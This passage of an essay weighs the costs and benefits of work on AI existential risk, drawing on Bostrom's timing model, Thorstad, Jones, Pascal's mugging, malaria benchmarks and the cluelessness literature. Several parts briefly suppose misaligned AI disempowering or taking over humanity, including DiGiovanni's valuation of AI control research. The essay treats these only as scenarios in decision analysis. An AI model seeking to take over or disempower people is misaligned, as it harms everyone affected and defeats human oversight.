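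Some of this backlash has arrived. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. But companies usually fight costly rules, so quieter campaigning might not have prevented this. The risk of backlash comes mainly from public campaigning, and less from research or technical advice for officials. Saying nothing in public is also risky, because politicians will write AI laws even if they haven't heard about the gravest dangers.

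Failed warnings may damage the field's credibility, which was one of Robin Hanson's reasons for waiting. Two cases give some idea of how much. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and many researchers mocked the decision. The company released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no company paused and no catastrophe followed.

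Neither episode did obvious lasting damage, since governments signed the Bletchley Declaration only months after the letter. Schmied did not include loss of credibility in his main list because few people in the field now make confident predictions of doom. Predicting that a system will kill everyone by a particular year, such as 2030, risks much more credibility than warning that it could be dangerous if it passes a certain test.

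### The cost of delay

Even a successful effort to slow AI down would do harm, because people would go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. Bostrom estimates how large that harm might be. He considers only people alive now and asks when they should want superintelligence to arrive. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a risky operation.

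In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would end ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

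It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount future years at 3% annually, most of the extra centuries add little value, and the limit falls from 97% to about 44%. With the same discount, if life after superintelligence were twice as good, the limit would rise to about 72%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than the share of people who die in the meantime and so lose their chance of a long life. With his figures, the reduction equals that share when the risk has fallen to about 19%, so people should launch AI then.

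The table, based on figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how the best waiting time changes with each added assumption. The risk falls by 10% a year except in the last column.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | Launch at once |
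| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years |
| Life afterwards is also twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | Launch at once |
| People are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years |

If the starting risk is 50% and research is making good progress, the best choice in the model is to wait for years before launching. An immediate launch is best mainly when the risk is already low or when waiting would do little to reduce it.

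In the basic model, risk compensation can also completely offset a safety gain. If a breakthrough cut the starting risk from 80% to 50%, people would launch four years sooner, still at a risk of 19%. Faster progress, however, would lower the risk at launch. If research halved the risk every year, it would be worth waiting until the risk was about 3%.

If safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before full release. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pausing too early wastes time and may make people less willing to pause again when it would help. It could also drive work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban.

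The most common criticism of Bostrom is that he leaves out future generations. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake if it lowered the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom also counts only people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. Many people want their children and humanity to survive, and would not accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

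A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that death isn't the worst possible outcome, since a few powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom replied to his critics that it is useful to work out what follows from one moral view at a time, and that this view need not be the whole truth. The paper says that its models don't support any particular policy.

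The basic model also overstates the harm of a short delay. It spreads deaths evenly over a 40-year life expectancy, so 2.5% of people die each year. But Bostrom reports that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. At that death rate, if risk fell by a tenth each year, a short wait would be worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 6%, rather than 19%.

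This argument is about delay, so it counts against early pauses and bans but hardly at all against technical research. Even someone who cares only about people now alive could favour slowing down if the extra time made AI much safer. In Gan's calibrated model, a common limit on the speed of research lengthens the final stage of AI development from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. At current rates, about 260 million people would die during the extra 51 months. That is roughly 3% of humanity, which is small compared with a 71-percentage-point reduction in a risk to everyone. But those figures assume that safety research keeps making progress. If it made none, a slower pace could increase the risk, because people would spend longer living with dangerous systems they had not learned to control.

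## What else could the same people and money do?

AI risk work can do good, cause no harm and still be the wrong choice if the same people and money would have done more good elsewhere. In the formula for the value of a piece of work, B is the good they would have done elsewhere. Malaria prevention is a common benchmark for B because the evidence of what it achieves is unusually good.

### What a billion dollars would have to do

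GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates that saving a child's life from malaria costs about $5,000 on average, according to Giving What We Can's *We should’ve done it in 1955*. At that price, a billion dollars would save 200,000 people. About eight billion people are alive today, so a billion dollars of AI risk work would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000, to save as many in expectation.

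The malaria figure needs adjusting, because the charities could not spend a billion dollars at once. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* puts the Against Malaria Foundation's shortfall for nets in 2026 at about $200 million, and the Malaria Consortium's room to expand its seasonal medicine programme at $100–200 million a year. But GiveWell aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 to 2032, so a donor could spread the money over several years. Later dollars may also achieve less. In 2025 GiveWell estimated that its grants were on average 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, but it generally accepted anything above 8 times. If an extra dollar does half as much good as the average one, AI risk work has to lower the chance of extinction by only 0.00125 points to do as much good.

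Counting years of life has the opposite effect, because malaria mostly kills young children. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) derives a benchmark of about $100 per year of life from GiveWell's estimates. If the average person has 40 years left, the threshold is about 0.003 points.

These adjustments are small compared with the uncertainty about AI risk work. Researchers can test bed nets by giving them to some villages before others and counting deaths, but they can't test extinction prevention this way because there is only one Earth. If the chance of extinction were 1%, an experimenter would need more than 100 million Earths with the extra spending, and as many without it, to distinguish a difference of 0.0025 percentage points from chance. Forecasts aren't precise enough to measure a difference that small either. The experts and superforecasters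 in the 2022 tournament differed by 2.6 percentage points on the risk of extinction from AI, about a thousand times as much.

A donor can still work out how effective work on AI risk would have to be to beat malaria prevention. Suppose the field will spend $2.75 billion over the next ten years, which would pay for 1,100 people at $250,000 each per year. If returns are logarithmic and doubling that sum would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, an extra billion dollars would lower it by about 0.045 points, 18 times the reduction needed. The work would beat malaria prevention as long as a doubling lowered the risk by more than about 0.0056 points. That is a small reduction, but nobody can show that a doubling would achieve it.

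Work on AI risk needs to achieve far less to match malaria prevention if we count future generations and can foresee our effects on them. In 2013 Nick Bostrom described a future in which Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. A billion dollars spent on AI risk would then match the same amount spent on malaria prevention if it lowered the chance of extinction by two billionths of a percentage point. Some philosophers conclude from calculations like this that reducing existential risk is vastly more valuable than fighting poverty or disease.

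### Why high risk can make safety work less valuable

David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate of Carlsmith's reviewers, rejects that conclusion. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts for the sake of argument that future people matter as much as present ones, but disputes the arithmetic.

His simplest model gives each century of human life the same value, v, and assumes the same chance of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then

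v × (1 − r) ÷ r

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later risks, the gain is f × v, whatever the level of risk. When the risk is high, there is more danger to remove, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Reducing it by one percentage point is worth only a tenth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%.

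So people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to claim that reducing the danger is astronomically valuable. Thorstad tries several ways to rescue this claim. If later centuries are worth more, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is still worth only half as much as the present century. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth about 0.56 centuries.

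The best reply is the *time of perils hypothesis*, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, measured in centuries of human life, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
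| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Reducing the risk now is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend to someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The person at risk for a weekend should spend a lot on surviving, but the one at risk for a year will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

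Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future even more dangerous. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds their accounts too vague to support a reduction of a hundredfold or more.

Another reply matters particularly for AI, but he sets it aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. A well-aligned superintelligence might end the time of perils by managing every later risk. If that happened within this century and the risk then fell to 0.1%, the 10% cut would be worth about 20 centuries by his formula. This argument would favour AI risk work over work on other existential risks, but it relies on a forecast about superintelligence that nobody can check.

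Thorstad also thinks Bostrom's numbers make a huge achievement look small. Bostrom claimed that lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Most of those lives lie in the very distant future. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving the full billion years, extinction risk would have to fall below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many advocates estimate for this century. People today may be able to lower the risk in this century or the next few, but they have little control over the risk a million centuries from now.

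These are strong objections to astronomical estimates, but they don't show that malaria prevention is the better choice. Ten billion people living for a century live 10^12 years in total. In Thorstad's simplest model, with a 20% risk, preventing extinction this century saves five such centuries in expectation. A billion dollars spent on reducing the risk would then save as many years of life as malaria prevention if it lowered the risk by 0.0002 percentage points, about a fifteenth of the reduction needed when only present people count.

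### Pascal's mugging

Another worry is that astronomical stakes can seem to justify sacrifices for a tiny chance of success. Philosophers illustrate this with a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed stranger promises a passer-by to save a trillion people by magic in exchange for his wallet. The passer-by thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that this is true. But that chance is still worth 1,000 lives in expectation, so he apparently ought to hand over the wallet. If he is more sceptical, the stranger can promise to save more people.

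Almost everyone thinks the passer-by should keep his wallet, but it is hard to say why. One proposal is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some limit. But people can divide a serious danger into many small ones, each below the limit, and end up ignoring all of it.

Many people who worry about AI say Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to them, because they put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent. Households insure against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in any year, and nobody calls that Pascal's mugging. The death of eight billion people would also be bad enough to justify a lot of effort, even if we ignore the distant future.

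This is a good answer to anyone who says the danger is too unlikely to consider. But a person choosing a career also needs to know the chance that their own work will prevent the catastrophe, which may be one in a million even if the risk is 50%. Defenders of AI safety work can compare this to voting. One vote has a tiny chance of deciding a national election, but few people think voters are victims of Pascal's mugging, because the votes together determine who wins. The comparison works if AI safety researchers as a group can noticeably reduce the risk. It is weaker if the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, because political scientists can estimate the chance of a tied election from polls and past results.

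The worry is therefore most serious for projects that nobody would support without counting trillions of future people. A donor can check by leaving those people out of the calculation and seeing whether the project still looks worthwhile.

### How much should a country spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford University uses an economic model that leaves out future people. He starts with the roughly $10 million that American government agencies will spend to prevent one death. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. Jones also notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

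If a country spends a share s of its income on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

δ is the remaining risk of extinction. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious guesses are 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, which make the best share about 1.8% of GDP.

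In the full model, η depends mainly on ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on it. Jones's baseline value for ξ is 0.5. He also assumes that the risk is 1%, that it arrives in ten years, and that half of it would remain no matter how much was spent.

| Assumptions | Best spending each year, % of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
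| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones then ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values, including starting risks from 0 to 2% and values of ξ from 0 to 0.99. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said he couldn't give an exact figure.

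The results look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one. If it counted all ten years' costs, the first dollar of spending in the baseline case would return about 40 cents, and spending would be worthwhile only if the starting risk were above about 2.4%. Many AI researchers' estimates are higher than that, and on those estimates some spending is still worthwhile.

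Jones's model also doesn't show whether a donor should switch from malaria prevention to AI risk. It estimates what Americans should pay to protect themselves, and they value their own lives at about 2,000 times what it costs to save a child from malaria. With ξ at 0.5 and an economy of $29 trillion, the first billion dollars would lower the risk by about 0.000012 percentage points, roughly 1/200 of the reduction needed to match malaria prevention. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, a billion dollars lowered the risk by nearly 4,000 times as much. The logarithmic assumption suits a small field better, but the result depends heavily on how much spending lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

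Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach an even stronger conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that people should be willing to give up at least 10% of their consumption every year to avoid a risk of just 1%, and they call current underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". But they compare a world with the risk to one where the payments have eliminated it, so their figure measures the value of a complete solution. It doesn't estimate how much risk a real research programme would remove.

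### Health, animals, pandemics and nuclear war

Global health has more agreement about goals than AI, as well as better evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Holden Karnofsky said that nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI, whatever someone tries to do, another group is trying to do the opposite. He suggested that people who want a smaller but more reliably positive effect consider global poverty or farm animal welfare.

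Animal charities can affect very large numbers of animals at low cost. In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that campaigns to persuade companies to treat chickens better affect between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar. For the price of saving one child from malaria, such a campaign could affect 45,000 to 600,000 years of chicken life. Whether that is better than saving the child depends on how much chickens suffer and how much their suffering matters. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the second question. Advanced AI may also make some animal charity work redundant. Rob Wiblin thought this was most likely for work on technologies meant to replace factory farming in 10 or 20 years.

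Work on pandemics looks very good or very poor depending on the assumptions. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from disease by 1%. They estimated that risk in three ways. With one of the estimates, the programme would cost $18–50 per year of life saved, well below the $100 benchmark for malaria. Thorstad recalculated that cost assuming that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, so another disaster would prevent many of the future lives counted as saved. The cost rose to $7,100–20,000, or $35,000–100,000 if the programme reduced the risk only in this century. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimate of the risk, the programme would still cost only $250–1,000 per year of life under both of Thorstad's assumptions.

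But these figures cover only extinction. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people without coming close to ending humanity, and better vaccines and monitoring would also help against outbreaks like it. The correction for other dangers applies to AI risk work as well, since people saved from AI could still die in a nuclear war.

The case for working on nuclear risk is that the weapons already exist and the field has lost funding. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of its largest private funders, announced in 2021 that it would withdraw. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. So someone who cares mostly about people alive today has more reason to work on nuclear risk than someone who cares mostly about future generations. The main difficulty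 is that a few governments control the weapons and have little reason to listen to outsiders.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

AI also does harm now, through biased decisions, fake pornography, misinformation and lost jobs. Some critics think warnings about extinction distract from these problems. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday".

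Experiments have found little sign that talk of AI's existential risks distracts the public from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies with 10,800 participants in total from the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely and serious those outcomes were.

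Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. There was a hint of a distraction effect in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study found no such effect.

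*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this research that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the participants only read a few headlines once, and they could rate both dangers as serious. A legislature has a limited number of days to debate AI, so spending more time on one bill leaves less for others.

Scott Alexander wrote *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021) after the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that people should worry about AI's present harms instead of superintelligence. Alexander pointed out that nobody tells campaigners to stop worrying about police brutality because the police also fake evidence. Each concern makes people more willing to believe the other. Unrelated concerns, such as obstruction in Congress and new variants of Covid-19, mostly don't affect each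 other. He could think of hardly any other case where people claimed that one worry was crowding out another, though early in 2020 a few articles told readers to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus.

His argument about money is stronger. If the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, stopped supporting AI safety research, it would probably spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics. It would not switch to algorithmic bias, because its donors care about existential risk. So a donation to AI risk work usually takes money from other work on existential risk. The argument applies less well to people. A graduate student in machine learning who joins an alignment group might otherwise have studied bias, and a university that hires an expert on one subject has one fewer post for the other.

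Concern about present harms may even help people who worry about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups and a campaign agency, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They find that concern rises when messages focus on nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

### What a larger field means for the next person

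In 2025 the field had about 600 people doing technical work and 500 doing policy, recruitment and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. If returns are logarithmic, a new technical researcher in 2025 would achieve half as much as one in 2022, and a new policy worker a fifth as much, other things being equal. Someone who estimated in 2022 that a policy job would do three times as much good as their best alternative would have to lower that estimate to 0.6 times for 2025, which means the alternative would do more good.

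Governments that had no AI policy in 2022 now have laws to enforce, so an extra policy worker is more useful than you would expect just from the number already working in the field.

Funding is harder to count, because AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety. Rough tallies put charitable funding for the field at a little over $100 million in 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year. GiveWell, by comparison, expects to make more than $1 billion in grants in 2026. The gap may be closing, because the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 to health research and "AI resilience" combined. It didn't say how it would divide the money.

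Small donors may still be useful even when there is more money. Karnofsky thinks the case for donating to AI risk work is getting stronger, because there are more good projects and it is awkward for one or two large funders to pay for all of them. Coefficient Giving, for instance, has had close ties to Anthropic through him and his wife, so an organisation that wants to judge AI companies independently may prefer to get its money elsewhere.

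Karnofsky has worked on both global health and AI. He thinks AI is probably the most important cause, but not by orders of magnitude, mainly because AI risk work can so easily do harm. When he was co-founding GiveWell, some people told him that anyone who understood AI would be crazy to spend time on GiveWell. He now thinks its success did a lot for AI safety, because doing anything well puts people in a good position to do more. He also puts a lot of weight on whether people will enjoy the work, and would not accept an argument that someone should drop an incredible opportunity in farm animal welfare or global poverty for mediocre AI work they didn't like.

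## If the long-run effects cannot be foreseen, is there any reason to act?

The comparisons so far have counted only effects that someone could estimate, but an action goes on having effects long after anyone can trace them. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells a story from a priest named Max Tremmel. Johann Kühberger, Tremmel's predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral, told him that he had once saved another boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler. If the story is true, an act of kindness led to millions of deaths.

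Philosophers use the term *cluelessness* for being unable to say whether an action's total effects are good or bad in expectation. Someone who judges actions by all their consequences and is clueless about AI risk work can't justify that work by estimating what it will achieve this century.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves imagines stopping to help an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do is partly a result of the helper's decision. These effects do not die away, because the number of altered lives grows with each generation. The good and bad effects do not cancel out either. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin 10,000 times, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, will end up about 80 steps from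 the start on average, and further away with more tosses.

Even so, Greaves thinks the helper has nothing to worry about. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. In cases like this, called simple cluelessness, the unknown effects cancel in expectation, though not in fact, so the known benefit is reason enough to help.

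The argument relies on treating possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours one over another. Like Scott Alexander's 50% rule, that principle can give different answers depending on how someone divides the possibilities. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle, and that people need some version of it even to interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

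Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is malaria nets. Saving children may make the population larger, or parents may respond by having fewer children. A larger population may damage the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign charities may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. None of these possible effects is matched by an equally likely opposite effect, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel. AI risk work raises the same problem, because it could prevent a catastrophe or bring dangerous systems sooner, and the evidence for each is quite different.

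### When reasonable estimates disagree

Suppose that in the long run a project will do either 8 units of good or 7 units of harm, compared with doing nothing. The evidence is so mixed that the chance of a good result could reasonably be anything from one third to two thirds. The project's expected value is then between

(⅓ × 8) − (⅔ × 7) = −2

and

(⅔ × 8) − (⅓ × 7) = +3

In standard decision theory, people should settle on one probability and act on it. Greaves explores an alternative called *imprecise credences*, in which a person's beliefs consist of a whole set of probabilities because the evidence doesn't favour any of them over the others. Such a person needs a different rule for choosing. Under the *maximality rule*, they should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. In the example, neither option does, so they may do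 the project or leave it.

Now suppose the project also brings a guaranteed benefit of half a unit, such as a useful skill for the people who work on it. Its value then runs from −1.5 to +3.5, and there is still no verdict. The two options were therefore never tied, since any guaranteed benefit, however small, would have broken a tie. Here only a guaranteed benefit of more than 2 units would settle the matter.

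Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to give a critically ill child a treat, such as a day as Batman's sidekick. When Mogensen wrote, the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500 by providing bed nets. But if future generations count, even a tiny change in the chance of human extinction matters far more than either benefit, and nobody knows whether nets raise or lower that chance. Mogensen thinks reasonable estimates vary so widely that at least one favours the wish. If so, an impartial donor who follows the rule doesn't have to prefer the nets.

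Mogensen doubts that projects aimed directly at reducing extinction risk escape this problem, because there is no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims and nobody can wait thousands of years to check. He expects the rule would permit work on AI risk but not require it.

Mogensen admits that he can't prove the estimates must be so widely spread, and he is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are right. Oddly, the rule also lets someone pass up a sure gain. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, while a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the chance of rain could reasonably be anything from 20% to 80%, each bet's expected value is anywhere from −$5 to +$10, so the rule lets someone refuse each in turn.

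A stricter rule permits only options that are best on at least one of the estimates. It might rule out Make-A-Wish, because if nets do harm by adding to overpopulation, family planning would be a better use of the money than granting wishes. By the same reasoning, someone who fears that safety research speeds up AI should consider paying for efforts to slow AI down rather than simply keeping the money. However, Mogensen warns that it isn't obvious that such alternatives would work.

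### Effects that nobody has thought of

Greaves and Mogensen mostly discuss effects that people can name. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds the problem of *unawareness*. People can describe some possible outcomes only in vague terms, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and haven't thought of others at all.

The outcomes they have thought of are also a biased sample, because what occurs to people depends on what they read, whom they talk to and what interests them. Someone eager to act may think mostly of reasons to act. In DiGiovanni's example, someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds may later realise that public sympathy for AI systems could help a misaligned one take over. She then has reason to suspect that she has missed other effects, but she can't tell from this one how many there are or whether they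 are mostly good or bad.

DiGiovanni applies this to research on AI control. He considers four kinds of future: one in which AI systems have disempowered humanity, one shaped by benevolent people, one shaped by malevolent people, and everything else. The value of the work is the change it makes to the probability of each future, multiplied by how good that future is, and added up. In his first case, the work makes the AI-run future 2 percentage points less likely. The benevolent future becomes 1 point more likely, the malevolent one 0.1 points and everything else 0.9 points. If those futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the total is

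(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

Each row of the table starts from a different set of assumptions and shows how changing them can reverse the result.

| What is uncertain | Favourable assumption | Unfavourable assumption |
|---|---|---|
| How good the benevolent future is | Worth 2: total +0.0058 | Worth 0.2: total −0.0122 |
| Whether the work makes AI takeover less likely | 0.5 points less likely: +0.0005 | 0.5 points more likely: −0.0045 |
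| What happens when the work prevents a takeover | The benevolent future: +0.0010 | Mostly something else, which is bad: −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up. He uses wide ranges because he thinks nobody can justify narrower ones. The table therefore shows what follows from wide ranges, but not that the ranges must be so wide. The first reversal requires a future run by benevolent people to be worth less than one run by AI systems that had disempowered humanity, which many people would reject. The third is harder to dismiss because it requires only that a world saved from AI takeover often goes on to suffer another catastrophe, such as a war fought with new weapons.

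Greaves herself, writing with William MacAskill, has denied that the uncertainty is this deep. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they claim that every reasonable estimate has AI risk work saving more than one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni thinks they underrate the ways the work could backfire. Saving a child from malaria costs about $5,000, so even if they are right, their claim would rule out net harm without showing that AI risk work is a better use of money.

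### Four ways out

One reply is that people should settle on a single best estimate anyway, which would at least stop them from refusing the guaranteed $5. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Greaves thinks this reply may be correct, while Mogensen calls it naive. Lewis defends it on practical grounds, arguing that people make better decisions with precise numbers than with ranges. He adds that forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so their guesses about the long run should also be worth something.

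The objection is that the choice of number is arbitrary. In the example that ran from −2 to +3, a 50% chance of a good result makes the project worth +0.5, while a 45% chance makes it worth −0.25. The decision depends on a few percentage points that nobody can defend. The forecasting record supports Lewis only weakly, because forecasters' accuracy over two or three years was almost unrelated to their views about 2100.

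Others would extrapolate from the effects they can see. If those look good on balance, they assume that the rest are similar or cancel out. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) replies that learning of a new effect ought to change what people believe about those still undiscovered, so there is no reason to expect the undiscovered effects to cancel out exactly. A commenter answers that if new discoveries show which way the estimates are biased, people can correct for the bias. DiGiovanni responds that the discoveries point in several directions.

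A more historical version of this reply is that an altruist in 1800 who promoted peace and the growth of knowledge would have done well without foreseeing much of what followed. But two centuries on one planet are weak evidence about the next million years, and it is less clear that the altruist would have done well if we count the suffering of animals in factory farms.

One cautious response is to keep options open, by saving money or doing research, so that better-informed people can decide later. DiGiovanni objects that these actions have unforeseeable effects too. Saving money may mean missing an opportunity that never returns, and successors may use their influence badly. Preventing extinction seems the clearest way to keep options open, because extinction is irreversible. But survival also leaves the worst futures possible, including permanent tyranny, and some ways of preventing an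 AI takeover would give a few people great power.

The most developed reply is *bracketing*, or setting aside the effects that one can't judge. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) offers two versions. DiGiovanni, one of its authors, has also expressed doubts about the idea. In the bottom-up version, a donor ignores everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better and adds up the effects on everyone else (Impartial Partially, *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, 2026). Suppose that on every estimate a bed net is worth 1 unit to the child who sleeps under it, while its effect on future people runs from −2 to +3. The donor sets aside the future people and buys the net. In the top-down version, the donor instead looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison has a clear answer.

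But the answer can depend on how someone divides up the effects. If the donor sorts them by possible outcome instead of by person, he might be confident only that nets make some particular good future slightly less likely, and so decide against them. Also, someone who cares about future people still cares about them when he can't tell how to help. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* avoids the calculation by starting with the reasons for and against a particular action, though a donor would still have to decide which distant effects provide reasons.

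DiGiovanni thinks bracketing arguably favours work with near-term benefits, which would change many people's priorities. It could still favour AI risk work that clearly lowered the risk of death for people alive today. A researcher who thought her work might just as easily raise that risk would have to leave that effect out of her decision.

### What if the effects fade?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has studied a related worry, that people's predictable influence on the future fades too quickly to matter. In his model, a project makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the near future. In each later year there is some chance that an unrelated event will wipe out the difference the project made. Humanity might die out anyway, for example, or a new civilisation might have arisen in its place. If that chance is r per year, the difference lasts 1 ÷ r years on average. If the population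 stays constant, the project's value is

value = p × v ÷ r

where p is the increase in the chance of survival and v is the value of one year of civilisation.

Suppose $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in a billion, and ten billion people are alive at any time. The project then gains 10 years of life for each year that the difference lasts. At $100 per year of life, the same money spent on malaria would gain 10,000 years. The long-term project therefore gains more if the difference lasts more than 1,000 years on average, which means r, the chance each year that the difference disappears, must be below 0.1%. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, r is at least 0.22%, and the project gains at most about 4,500 years of life. With a 2% risk per century, it would gain about 50,000 years if only extinction could erase the difference.

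Tarsney assumed that money achieves far less than this. With his cautious figures, and assuming people stay on Earth, the long-term project is better only if r is below about one in 100 million per year. If people spread through space, so that the number of lives at stake keeps growing, r can be as high as about one in 10,000.

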